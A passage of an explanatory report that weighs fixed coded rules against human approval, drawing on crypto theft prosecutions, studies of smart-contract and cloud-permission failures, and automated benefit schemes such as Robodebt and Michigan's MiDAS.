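Other defendants have tried to build on Eisenberg's acquittal. Brothers James and Anton Peraire-Bueno stood trial over about $25 million taken from traders on Ethereum. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that the judge declared a mistrial after jurors deliberated for three days without agreeing. The brothers had proposed transactions as bait for other people's trading programs. At a later hearing, described in DL News' *Court dispatch*, prosecutors said the brothers deceived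 others by switching the bait from a purchase to a sale and by using an invalid signature that caused software to reveal the programs' orders. A defence lawyer cited the Mango ruling and replied that the bait included no promise about the order in which transactions would run. The signature looks like the stronger ground for the prosecution, since a signature is meant to vouch for something, while a proposed trade may be only an offer.

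A comparable defence failed for Jonathan Spalletta, whom the US Department of Justice charged with computer fraud and money laundering over the exploitation of Uranium Finance, a cryptocurrency exchange. In July 2026 he told the judge that the charges were faulty because he had done nothing malicious with the exchange's code, according to Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*. His lawyer argued in closing that taking the money had not damaged the exchange, according to Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears*. The jury convicted him on 7 October after about two hours, as Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports.

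Prosecutors charged Spalletta with a kind of computer fraud that can be proved without a false statement, the element missing in the Mango case, so Spalletta's conviction after Eisenberg's acquittal does not show that the law changed. Juries also give no reasons, so the verdict does not show what the jurors thought of the argument about the code. Eisenberg's two commodities convictions might have survived if prosecutors had filed the case in another district. A count of wins and losses would therefore be weak evidence of whether courts treat code as permission, especially since it would omit every case in which nobody identified the person responsible or prosecutors declined to charge.

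Courts assign responsibility after the loss, often years later, so their rulings also don't measure how well a written rule protected anyone. Uranium's users lost their money in 2021. Investigators seized about $31 million of cryptocurrency in February 2025, and the conviction came 20 months after the seizure.

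## Measurements across many contracts and cloud accounts

Incident reports show how particular rules failed, but not which kinds of failure are common. Larger studies cover hundreds of thefts or thousands of permissions, but some count excess permissions, some count flaws that an attacker could exploit, and some count actual losses. An office cleaner whose key also opens the safe has an excess permission. If the cleaner leaves the key in an unlocked drawer, that is a flaw a thief could exploit, but there is no loss until a thief takes something from the safe.

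*A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (Vidal, Ivaki and Laranjeiro, 2026) similarly distinguishes a fault inside a contract from a failure observable from outside. The same fault can produce different failures in different settings, and several faults can produce the same failure. A list of the faults in contracts' code is therefore not enough to determine how the contracts fail in practice.

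### Where the money went

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) compares two public records from January 2022 to late March 2026. The first contains 23,818 findings from security audits, in which an outside firm reads a contract's code and reports problems. The second contains 218 incidents, with total losses of about $7.76 billion, from the archive of rekt.news, a site that documents cryptocurrency thefts. Beyer left out frauds by a project's own team and entries without a plausible figure for the amount stolen.

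| Main cause | Incidents | Losses ($ million) | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen private keys | 45 | 1,894 | 24.4% |
| Phishing and other deception of people | 12 | 1,511 | 19.5% |
| Faulty access control | 30 | 994 | 12.8% |
| Manipulated prices | 43 | 666 | 8.6% |
| Attacks on bridges between blockchains | 4 | 593 | 7.6% |
| Forged or reused signatures | 2 | 516 | 6.6% |
| Errors in a contract's logic | 37 | 298 | 3.8% |
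| Arithmetic errors | 7 | 288 | 3.7% |
| Flash loans (borrowed and repaid within one transaction) | 5 | 266 | 3.4% |
| Reentrancy | 14 | 256 | 3.3% |
| Compromised suppliers or software components | 7 | 243 | 3.1% |
| Captured votes | 5 | 206 | 2.7% |

Stolen keys and the deception of people account for 43.9% of the losses. Beyer's headline attributes 49.6% to these two causes, but that figure also includes compromised suppliers and captured votes, which Beyer groups with them because the cause lies outside the contract's code. Most of these losses are cases of misplaced authority.

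The four human causes' share of all losses depends on how Beyer classified a few very large cases. The Ronin bridge lost $624 million in 2022 after attackers obtained the keys of five of the nine validators that approved its transfers. Beyer describes this as a key theft, but puts the 2022 total for all four human causes at only $502 million, so the table must list Ronin under another heading. Counting it among the human causes would raise their share to about 58%.

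A few thefts also account for most of the losses. The eight largest incidents make up 50.6% of the total and the twenty largest 71.4%. The Bybit theft, in which staff approved a disguised transaction, makes up 18.4%. Without it, the four human causes' share of losses would fall from about 50% to 38%, closer to their 32% share of incidents. An insurer would care most about the share of losses, but the incident count better shows how these services usually fail, because a single theft cannot distort it.

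Logic errors, poor code quality and missing input checks make up 37.6% of what auditors reported, but Beyer links them to only 3.8% of losses. Stolen keys and phishing hardly appear in the audits, because a reviewer who reads a contract's code cannot see how its owners store their keys. Beyer concludes that audits cover less than people assume when they hear the word "security".

The mismatch may also arise because auditors often catch problems before a contract goes live. If auditors found every logic error and developers fixed them all, logic errors would be common in audit reports but cause no losses. The comparison therefore cannot show that auditors are looking for the wrong things.

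### Losses at audited services

Of the 218 incidents, 105 affected services that had had at least one public audit, and these accounted for about $4.3 billion, or 55% of the losses. These figures don't show whether audits help, because they leave out the services that nobody attacked. Suppose that attackers hit 100 of 1,000 services, and that 48 of the victims had been audited. To tell whether audited services were attacked less often than unaudited ones, we would also need to know how many of the 1,000 had been audited.

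| | Attacks on audited services | Attacks on unaudited services |
|---|---|---|
| 800 of 1,000 services audited | 48 of 800 (6%) | 52 of 200 (26%) |
| 200 of 1,000 services audited | 48 of 200 (24%) | 52 of 800 (6.5%) |

Audits appear to help a great deal in the first row and to do harm in the second. Even the true rates could be misleading, because a service that holds a lot of money is more likely both to pay for an audit and to attract thieves.

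Many of the losses also had causes that no code audit would cover. Beyer counts nine such cases among the twelve largest losses at audited services. The nine must include the theft from Fei/Rari, a lending service, but its cause was reentrancy, a coding flaw that auditors routinely look for, so eight is a fairer count. Those eight still make up about $2.8 billion of the $3.35 billion lost in the twelve cases. They include Bybit, where auditors had reviewed the contract but not the screen on which staff approved the theft.

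Where the code was at fault, Beyer says the flaw arose after the audit, was outside the audit's agreed scope, or was on a path that reviewers had not fully examined. Beyer works at Oak Security, an audit firm, and has a commercial interest in this explanation. The data don't show whether audits prevent many thefts or few.

### Fifty attacks traced to their origins

Rezaei, Eshghie and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, studied why contracts themselves fail. They collected 337 incident reports from four databases and prioritized those with the largest losses. They kept only attacks on Ethereum and compatible networks that involved at least one flaw in a smart contract, which excluded attacks caused solely by stolen keys, human error or broken infrastructure. This left 50 well-documented attacks from 2022 to early 2025, with total losses of $1.09 billion.

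They traced each attack to one of four origins. The losses below are the sums of the amounts they list for the individual attacks.

| Origin | What went wrong | Attacks | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol design | The rules allowed or rewarded something harmful | 12 (24%) | $379 million |
| Lifecycle and governance | People deployed, upgraded or controlled the contract badly | 12 (24%) | $313 million |
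| Outside dependencies | The contract trusted a manipulated price or an unchecked input | 12 (24%) | $223 million |
| Coding flaws | The code contained a familiar type of programming mistake | 14 (28%) | $179 million |

Coding flaws account for the most attacks of any group but the least money lost. The data lists one theft, from a service called LI.FI, twice with the same date, amount and transactions, so there were 49 distinct attacks. Removing the duplicate barely changes the shares.

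Assigning a single origin to each attack leaves out some of what happened. According to Rezaei and colleagues, only 19 of the 50 attacks depended on a code defect alone. The others combined several weaknesses or began with a human mistake. At Sturdy Finance, for example, the attacker used a form of reentrancy to distort a price and then profited from the distortion. Fixing either weakness might have prevented that theft, so calling one of them the cause is somewhat arbitrary.

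### Euler and the missing check

Euler, a lending service, shows how much the choice of category can matter. Its borrowers had to hold enough collateral to cover their debts. If a borrower fell short, anyone could repay part of the debt and take collateral at a discount, which gave people a reason to clear up bad loans quickly. A separate function let users donate collateral to the service's reserves.

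In March 2023 an attacker combined these two features, using a flash loan for capital. The simplified example below uses invented figures and a 20% discount, and the attacker controls both accounts.

| Step | First account's collateral | First account's debt | Attacker's balance outside that account |
|---|---|---|---|
| First account deposits $110 and borrows $100 | $110 | $100 | −$10 |
| First account donates $20 to the reserves | $90 | $100 | −$10 |
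| Second account repays $72 and takes $90 of collateral | $0 | $28 | +$8 |

The attacker abandons the first account, which still owes $28 with nothing to back it. The reserves have gained $20, so the service and its lenders together lose $8 to the attacker. On the real service, the attacker took about $197 million.

Rezaei and colleagues classify the Euler theft as a failure of protocol design. In their view, the code did what its developers intended, but that design was faulty because the discount rewarded borrowers for making themselves insolvent. Euler Labs' *War & Peace* (2024), a founder's first-person account, instead traces the theft to a single missing line of code in the donation function, which should have checked that the donor would still have enough collateral afterwards.

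The missing line was a coding error if Euler's specification was that no action may leave a borrower short of collateral, but the rule itself was wrong if nobody had considered why a borrower would give collateral away. The founder leans towards the second explanation, since an ordinary user would never want to make such a donation. Counting this case as a coding flaw would raise coding-flaw losses from $179 million to $376 million and cut protocol-design losses to $182 million. The ranking of flaw types by losses therefore depends on a judgement about what Euler's developers meant.

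Euler is also a difficult case for Beyer's defence of audits. In July 2022, the developers added the donation function to repair a smaller bug that earlier auditors had missed. The auditor that reviewed the repair also insured the service for $10 million, so it had a strong reason to be careful, yet it did not notice the missing check. Beyer's phrase about paths that reviewers had not fully examined may cover this case, but it only restates that the audit missed the flaw.

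The attacker returned the assets after three weeks of negotiation. The price of ether had risen in that time, so the assets were worth about $240 million, more than when the attacker took them. Both studies still list Euler as a loss of $197 million, which is a reasonable measure of how badly the rule failed but a poor one of what users finally lost.

### Nomad and the upgrade

Nomad ran a bridge, a service that locks a user's coins on one blockchain and issues equivalent coins on another. Before releasing locked coins, its contract had to check that the message requesting them was genuine by comparing the message's proof with a trusted value. Rezaei and colleagues report that an upgrade in 2022 set the trusted value to zero. Because the software treated a missing proof as zero, it accepted messages that had no proof.

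On 1 August 2022 an attacker used the error to withdraw coins, and others copied the transaction with small changes. Within hours, hundreds of these withdrawals had emptied the bridge of about $186 million.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later brought a complaint against Nomad's operator, *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc*. According to the complaint, the company wrote the new code in response to a security audit and deployed it without adequate tests. Most of its tests checked whether the contract accepted valid messages, not whether it rejected invalid ones, even though rejecting them was the contract's purpose.

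The complaint also alleges a slow response. A senior engineer had suggested circuit breakers, which stop a contract when something suspicious happens, but the company had not built any. Staff learned of the attack from a social media user and at first debated whether the screenshots were fake. An engineer on a plane then had to send pieces of code to a colleague by chat, and the company shut the bridge down only after it was empty. It recovered about $37.5 million. Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025) reports that the operator agreed to return money to users but neither admitted nor denied the regulator's allegations.

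At Euler and Nomad, as at Parity, a change meant to make the contract safer introduced the harmful code. Developers can correct mistakes by upgrading a contract, but someone has to check each correction because it is also a new rule.

### Why the two studies disagree

Rezaei and colleagues included only attacks that exploited a flaw in a contract, so their study omits Bybit, the largest theft in Beyer's data. They therefore could not have found that stolen keys and deception cause nearly half of all losses.

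Beyer, by contrast, includes 24 incidents at centralised exchanges, which are companies that hold customers' coins as a bank holds deposits. These incidents cost about $2.28 billion, typically through stolen keys or phishing. They are relevant to where cryptocurrency losses come from, but are little help in estimating how often a rule written into a contract is wrong.

The headline percentages also use different units, since Beyer's 49.6% is a share of money and the other study's figures for its four origins are shares of attacks. The studies also label attacks differently. Beyer lists Nomad under forged or reused signatures in one place and as an initialisation bug in another, while Rezaei and colleagues record it as an access control flaw that began with a clumsy upgrade.

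Both results are relevant to choosing between fixed rules and human approval. Rezaei and colleagues show that a rule can be harmful even when its code contains no familiar programming mistake. The losses in Beyer's study show that people with the power to approve or sign are often targeted. Neither these studies nor the incident reports give a failure rate for fixed rules or for human approval.

### From a flaw to a loss

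Counts of flagged contracts greatly overstate the number of losses to expect, because most flaws that researchers report never lead to a theft. Beyer cites a 2021 study by Perez and Livshits of 23,327 contracts that automated tools had flagged as vulnerable. Attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of them, and most of the money at risk was in a small number of contracts. Some warnings were probably false alarms, and many contracts may have held too little money to be worth attacking.

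The tools also miss important flaws. Beyer mentions another study, in which Chaliasos and colleagues tested five widely used tools against 127 high-impact attacks. The tools would have prevented only a minority of the attacks.

In *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding invariants, conditions that a contract checks whenever it runs, could have stopped real thefts. For example, a contract that swaps one currency for another can cancel any swap that returns less than 99.5% of the amount put in. For each of 28 past attacks on Ethereum, two researchers independently wrote an invariant, with up to eight hours per case. The researchers then replayed the attack against the amended contract.

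The added conditions stopped all 28 attacks. The team also replayed 108,637 earlier transactions to see whether they would have disrupted ordinary use. About 98.3% had the same result, 1.4% had a different one, and the rest were inconclusive. Changing 1.4% of transactions may be acceptable to prevent a theft, but on a busy service it could affect many customers.

The perfect score depended partly on hindsight. The researchers could read reports on each attack before they wrote the rule, and they accepted a rule only if it blocked the attack. Three automated tools that try to produce such rules without this help found only 2 of the 28. A short rule would often have been enough, but the developers of the original contracts had to guess which attacks would come.

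### Permissions that programs do not need

Studies of cloud accounts mostly count excess permissions. These are less directly tied to losses than contract flaws are, because they do no harm until someone takes over the program that holds them or the program malfunctions.

*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examined 789 serverless applications on AWS. These applications consist of small functions that the cloud provider runs in response to events such as a customer's order. In 376 of them (47.7%), the access policy granted more permissions than the functions needed.

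One application in the sample manages a list of tasks. Its five functions create, list, fetch, update and delete tasks, and all five share a policy with six permissions, although each needs only one. The function that lists tasks can therefore also delete them, so every task record would be at risk if an attacker took control of that function.

The researchers built a program called PrivLess that infers from a function's source code which permissions it needs. PrivLess finds each call to an AWS service, looks up the permission that the call requires, and compares the results with the policy. Some needs don't appear in the code. For example, a function may write to a log automatically. PrivLess therefore keeps certain unexplained permissions if the function already uses the same service in a similar way.

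The median application held nine permissions and needed one. In total, the policies granted 538,390 permissions. PrivLess identified 1,896 of them as necessary, so the researchers report that 99.65% could be removed. That percentage is so high mostly because of wildcards, the asterisks that cover every matching action. The 184 applications with wildcards in their permissions held about 98% of all permissions granted, while the others held about 15 each on average.

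PrivLess can overstate the excess because it may mark a necessary permission as unnecessary when it misses calls that go through some outside libraries or requests that a function sends directly over the web. The researchers tested the reduced policies on a handful of applications. In a simulated cloud, 29 of 31 functions behaved as they had before, including some that had already been failing. On AWS itself, 21 of 31 did. The researchers attribute only one failure to a permission that PrivLess had wrongly removed.

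Other features of the study probably lead it to understate the problem. The count covers actions but not the files or databases they apply to. A function that needs to read one folder but is allowed to read every folder therefore has no excess action, even though that kind of access made the Capital One theft so large. In 354 of the applications, the policy applied some permissions to every resource in the account. PrivLess also found an excess in only 59% of the applications with wildcards in their permissions. That is surprisingly low, because a wildcard nearly always covers actions that the program never uses. PrivLess may have recorded no excess where it found no calls to compare with the policy.

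The sample consists of public projects on GitHub with at least ten stars, a sign of interest from other users. Some may be demonstrations that never handled real data, and companies' private systems could be better or worse. The researchers looked only at code and policies, so their 47.7% figure does not measure how many applications were attacked.

It would be hard to infer which permissions an AI agent needs this way, because its source code does not list the calls it will choose to make. An administrator can check which permissions the agent has used, but its next task may require different ones.

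### Surveys by security companies

A much-quoted claim from 2022, that 99% of cloud identities have excessive permissions, is also based on past use. It comes from Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Cloud Threat Report, Volume 6*, which analysed more than 680,000 identities in 18,000 cloud accounts at over 200 organisations. The report counted a permission as excessive if it had gone unused for at least 60 days.

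That definition explains much of the result. A program that files annual tax returns would appear to have excess permissions for most of the year, and an identity with one unused permission counts the same as one with a thousand. The result is good evidence that organisations rarely trim permissions to match recent use, but it does not show that 99% of identities have permissions they could safely lose.

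The 99% is the share of identities in customers' accounts with permissions they had not used recently, while the 47.7% is the share of public applications with permissions their code does not need. The annual tax program would have excess permissions by the first test but not by the second. Because the measures differ, the gap between the two figures does not mean that cloud security improved after 2022.

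Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, found in its 2024 survey that more than 18% of virtual machines on AWS and 33% of those on Google Cloud had sensitive permissions. Someone who misuses these permissions can do serious damage, but the machines may need them to do their jobs.

Datadog's latest survey, *State of Cloud Security* (2026), draws on thousands of organisations that use the company's products. It gives no overall share of identities with excess permissions, but it covers related risks, including the age of access keys. If a key never expires, a thief can use it until someone cancels it. The share of AWS users with a key more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. Among Google Cloud service accounts, the share rose from about 17% to 29%, while among applications registered with Microsoft it has fallen since 2024, to about 13%.

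In the 2026 survey, 14% of organisations had virtual machines in the AWS account that manages all their other accounts, up from 9% a year earlier. An attacker who took over one of those machines could reach the whole organisation. Datadog does not report how often this happened, or how many of the old keys attackers stole.

Organisations are also adding rules that limit the damage from a stolen credential. A data perimeter blocks requests from outside a trusted account or network, even those with a valid credential. In 2026, 55% of the organisations that Datadog examined on AWS had some form of data perimeter, up from 40% in 2025. Most had attached it to individual storage folders, so an administrator has to remember to add it to each one. Only 2.3% had used the organisation-wide policies that can apply one to many accounts at once.

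## Laws and compliance standards turned into code

The DAO had no written specification, but laws and security standards are written texts that anyone can compare with the programs meant to apply them. Programmers still have to decide what the text requires in cases it does not mention. When researchers have asked several people to encode the same text, the results differed widely.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

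A speed limit is about as clear as a legal rule can be. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers to each write a program that issued speeding tickets. All of them worked from the same speeds, recorded by a commuter's Toyota Prius, and a table of speed limits for the route. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point and had two weeks. One group had to apply the letter of the law, another had to apply its intent, and a third received a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

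Some programs issued no tickets for the drive, which lasted about an hour, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. Traffic law had not needed to specify when one speeding offence ends and the next begins, because a police officer normally takes a single reading, while a sensor takes them continuously.

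Suppose the limit is 50 mph and a car records these speeds over ten seconds: 49, 51, 52, 51, 49, 53, 58, 57, 52, 49.

| Programmer's reading of the law | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit is an offence | 7 |
| Every unbroken stretch above the limit is an offence | 2 |
| As above, but only if the car exceeds the limit by more than 5 mph | 1 |
| As above, but only if the car exceeds the limit by more than 10 mph | 0 |

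All four programs could be free of coding errors. Some of the students' programs may have contained ordinary bugs, and the range of tickets does not show how much of the variation came from them.

A strict reading can also punish drivers for things they barely control. On hilly roads, the car exceeded the speed limit even with cruise control set exactly at the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could add a secret exception for herself.

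Legislators may have set the speed limit assuming that police would overlook small violations. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, therefore argue that an agency that automates one stage of enforcement should preserve human judgement at another. But an officer with the discretion to excuse a driver on a hill could also use it to favour a friend. Lawmakers can instead write the leniency into the rule, like the grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds that many red-light cameras allow. Every driver then gets the same tolerance, but someone with the authority to change the rule has to choose it. Shay and her co-authors warned against leaving such choices to outside contractors.

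### Independent versions of the same statute

Most statutes are long enough that several people may have to share the work of encoding them. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) tested how closely different people's encodings agree. Two groups of four law students in Dhaka translated sections of Australia's Copyright Act into formal logic. They first picked out basic statements that can be true or false, such as "copyright subsists in the work", and then combined them into if-then rules.

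The paper compares its results with an earlier experiment by Witt and colleagues, in which three experienced coders translated mostly the same sections. The table shows the share of statements and rules on which the versions agreed. The figures in brackets are the shares after researchers reconciled differences in wording.

| | Basic statements | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Three coders working independently | 4% (40%) | 0% (17%) |
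| Three coders after agreeing on shared terms | 58% (85%) | 1% (39%) |
| Two trained groups working independently | 47% (58%) | 18% (38%) |
| Two trained groups with researchers monitoring | 89% (98%) | 87% (97%) |

Many of the differences did not affect the meaning. For example, "the first publication of the work took place in Australia" can become a statement about the publication or one about the work. But such differences can still cause errors when coders combine their work. If one coder's rule applies to "work first published in Australia" and another coder records the fact as "first publication took place in Australia", the computer treats the two as unrelated and does not apply the rule.

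The high agreement under monitoring is hard to interpret. The students encoded different sections under monitoring than they did alone, and the researchers may have steered both groups towards the same answers. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because two groups can misread a statute in the same way.

### Lawyers on the team

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested accuracy directly by asking 15 teams to build a legal advice tool from a short excerpt of the US Bankruptcy Code on debts that a person still owes after bankruptcy. The excerpt covered debts from fraud, domestic support such as child support, and student loans. A court can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student.

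Courts agree that each kind of debt must be considered separately. Only two of the 15 tools did this correctly, one of the six from teams with a law student and one of the nine from teams without. There were too few teams to learn much about whether the law students helped.

Suppose a user owes both child support and a student loan. A correct tool tells her that she must keep paying the child support, then asks about hardship to see whether a court might cancel the loan. Some teams' tools stopped as soon as she mentioned child support, so she would never learn that the loan might be cancelled. Other teams thought the law let people escape debts from fraud by taking out a student loan. One programmer said this didn't seem right but accepted that reading of the text.

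The law students gave no incorrect information when they discussed the law directly. Problems arose when they passed their knowledge to the programmers through outlines and flowcharts, some of which did not specify what the tool should do for a user with several kinds of debt. The programmers guessed or followed the incomplete instructions. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the tool. The mixed team that succeeded kept returning to the law while building the tool, and its law student learned enough about programming to write the final instructions in a form close to code.

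None of the teams without a law student recognised that the phrase "undue hardship" is legally ambiguous. Six of them copied it into a question and left the user to interpret it, two used a definition from disability law, and one omitted the exception. All the law students saw the ambiguity, but five of their six teams resolved it by making the courts' tests stricter. Several wanted a clear boundary that a computer could apply, so they replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although judges have cancelled the loans of people above that line. The sixth team told users to consult a lawyer.

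The participants did not notice the errors in their tools. They were students with at most five hours for the task, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to companies that refine legal software over many years. The sessions took place in 2021, and a current language model would probably treat the three kinds of debt separately, as courts do, so this particular error may now be easier to avoid.

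Lawyers might catch such errors if they could read the finished code. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language designed for this purpose and describes a test with French lawyers who had taken a two-hour course. In the second round, seven said they could certify that a program followed the law exactly, but only two of them spotted the bug that had been deliberately put in it. The paper calls this result very encouraging. It is reasonable for two hours of training, but the other five were willing to certify a faulty program.

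### How Robodebt created debts

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The scheme applied a wrong rule to hundreds of thousands of people. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures were annual.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the calculation. The system divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the average with the income she had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the system asked her for evidence that she had reported correctly. If she failed to provide it, the agency demanded repayment. In simplified form,

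alleged debt = sum of [P − B(Y/26)] over the fortnights on benefits,

where P is the benefit paid, Y is annual income and B(x) is the benefit due to someone who earns x in a fortnight.

Suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (the figures are invented). A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Her annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight.

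| While she is on benefits | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Supposed overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

Deanna Amato, whose 2019 court case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, was in a similar position. She had worked full-time for half of the financial year, then stopped to study and claimed a student allowance.

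Averaging gives the right answer if a person's income is the same every fortnight. An analysis for the Royal Commission into the scheme, summarised by Austaxpolicy, found that this was rare. Among people with income, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on Newstart, an unemployment benefit, had stable income throughout a financial year. More than 90% of those with variable income had periods when it differed from their average by over $100 a fortnight. Since 1980 governments had changed the law more than 20 times to encourage benefit recipients to take part-time and casual work, so irregular earnings were partly a result of government policy.

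The central failure was the designers' choice of an unlawful rule, not a coding error, because the program calculated the average as they intended. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the Social Security Act. The Department of Social Services had advised before the launch that the proposed use of averaging was unlawful. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention the averaging or the legal problem.

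The scheme also removed a human safeguard. The Royal Commission found that officials had previously used averaging only occasionally, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the result was reliable, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ. Robodebt kept the formula but made recipients responsible for disproving the result, sometimes for income earned as far back as 2010. A recipient who missed the letter or had lost her payslips could owe money based only on the average.

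The scheme took years to correct, even though the government could have stopped it at any time. After public criticism in late 2016, the government paused it in January 2017. In April the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, found that the scheme was operating within the law, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation and that another misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by the four other people it investigated. The government stopped relying solely on averages in November 2019, about two months after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the method were unlawful.

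Compensation has taken longer still. A 2021 settlement paid victims about A$112 million in 2022, in addition to refunds and cancelled debts. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average payment would be about A$3,800. Claimants' lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

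### Michigan and Colorado

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a fraud detection system launched in 2013. MiDAS spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Someone who earned wages in January and claimed benefits after losing her job in February could therefore appear to have hidden income. The system sent her a questionnaire, and if she did not answer within ten days, it could record a finding of fraud without an official examining the case. She then faced a penalty of up to four times the supposed overpayment.

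In Michigan's first review of fully automated fraud findings, 93% were wrong. A larger review found that about 85% of some 40,000 automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the comparison does not prove that their involvement halved the error rate. But the 44% error rate shows that having an employee somewhere in the process was a poor safeguard. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action over the false accusations.

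The rules that spread wages and treated silence as evidence of fraud were wrong even if programmers implemented them correctly. Claimants also challenged the legality of the process, arguing that the state had taken their money without giving them a fair chance to respond. Removing human review made these problems worse because nobody had to check whether an unanswered questionnaire had reached the worker.

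Colorado's benefits system is a clearer example of coding errors that made software depart from the law. The legal scholar Danielle Citron reported in 2008 that programmers had built more than 900 incorrect rules into it. According to Escher and colleagues, the system included a question about whether people applying for food assistance were "beggars", a term that appears in neither the law nor the administrative guidance. Caseworkers still dealt with applicants, but they relied on the software's questions and results.

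*The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes errors of this kind in benefit systems mostly to mistakes or inattention. It adds that many systems kept no record of how they reached decisions, which made them hard to challenge.

Tests based on the statute could have caught many of Colorado's errors before the system went live. Tests might have missed Australia's error, because a tester who treated averaging as the correct method would have expected the woman in the example to owe $5,850, and the program would have passed.

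### Passing a check for "appropriate" access

Security standards often contain words that software cannot test directly. The HIPAA Security Rule, a US health privacy regulation, requires organisations to ensure that staff have "appropriate access" to electronic health information. Whether access is appropriate depends on a person's job, which an access policy usually does not describe. Automated checks therefore test a related property instead. For example, one AWS check fails any customer-written policy that allows every action on every resource.

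Suppose a hospital receptionist needs to use the appointment calendar but has no reason to read medical records.

| What the receptionist's policy allows | Automated check | Appropriate access? |
|---|---|---|
| Every action on every resource | fail | no |
| Reading, changing and deleting every medical record | pass | no |
| Reading every medical record | pass | no |
| Reading and changing the appointment calendar | pass | yes |

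The check flags the most dangerous policy, but two of the three policies that pass still violate the requirement. The broad firewall policy in the Capital One illustration would also pass, because it allowed only saving, listing and copying files. AWS warns customers that its collections of checks do not guarantee compliance with a standard, but a manager who sees "pass" beside the name of the requirement may still assume the hospital meets it.

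In Yeboah-Duako and Datta's sample of serverless applications, about 109 of the 376 with excess permissions had wildcards. A check for wildcards alone would have missed the other 71% but flagged the applications that held nearly all the excess permissions, so its coverage depends on whether an auditor counts applications or permissions.

Organisations can also measure coverage by counting the requirements that have an automated check. If software tests something related to 80 of a standard's 100 requirements, a company can report 80% coverage even if each check detects only a small share of violations. To estimate how many violations a check misses, someone has to examine a sample of the systems that passed it.

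A hospital could write a more precise check by listing the access each job needs and comparing every policy with the list. This would catch the receptionist's access to medical records. But someone has to write the list and update it when jobs change, and any mistake in the list becomes a mistake in the check. Another common check is whether a manager has recently reviewed each person's access. Software can confirm that the manager clicked "approve" by the deadline, but not that she considered what the person needed.

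### When a language model writes the policy

A language model can turn a job description or a paragraph of a standard into a policy much faster than a person can. The AutoCedar experiment showed that these policies are often wrong, but less often when a reviewer first approves the requirements in small pieces.

The Catala test shows how easily a reviewer can miss a mistake, although the lawyers in it had to read code in an unfamiliar programming language. A short statement such as "receptionists may read medical records" should be easier to judge, which is a good reason to ask reviewers to approve the requirements as well as the finished policy.

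Better models should make fewer coding errors, and a model that knows the law may also warn its user about an unlawful instruction. That warning would have helped in Colorado, where the errors were mostly unintentional. It would probably have made less difference to Robodebt, because officials went ahead with averaging despite legal advice against it.

### What encoding a rule can reveal

Supporters of encoding law reply that the process exposes problems in the text. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) explains that it can help identify inconsistencies in regulation and reduce ambiguity. The speed-limit experiment supports this to some extent, because the programmers had to decide whether a long stretch of speeding was one offence or many. Legislators could resolve that ambiguity before the law is enforced.

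The bankruptcy experiment suggests that encoding a law is not enough to expose its ambiguities, since only the teams with a law student noticed the ambiguity in "undue hardship". *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* points out that developers can build their own interpretation of an ambiguous rule into the software.

Encoding a rule does make its application more consistent, which can make errors easier to reverse. Robodebt applied the same formula throughout, so the government could cancel all the debts based on averaging without deciding what each person had earned. If thousands of officials had misjudged cases for different reasons, someone would have had to reopen each file.

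A correction on this scale requires records of which rule produced each decision, and many of the older benefit systems did not keep them. Corrections can also come too late. The New Daily reports that some people pursued by Robodebt went without food or took their own lives.

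## How case-by-case human approval performs

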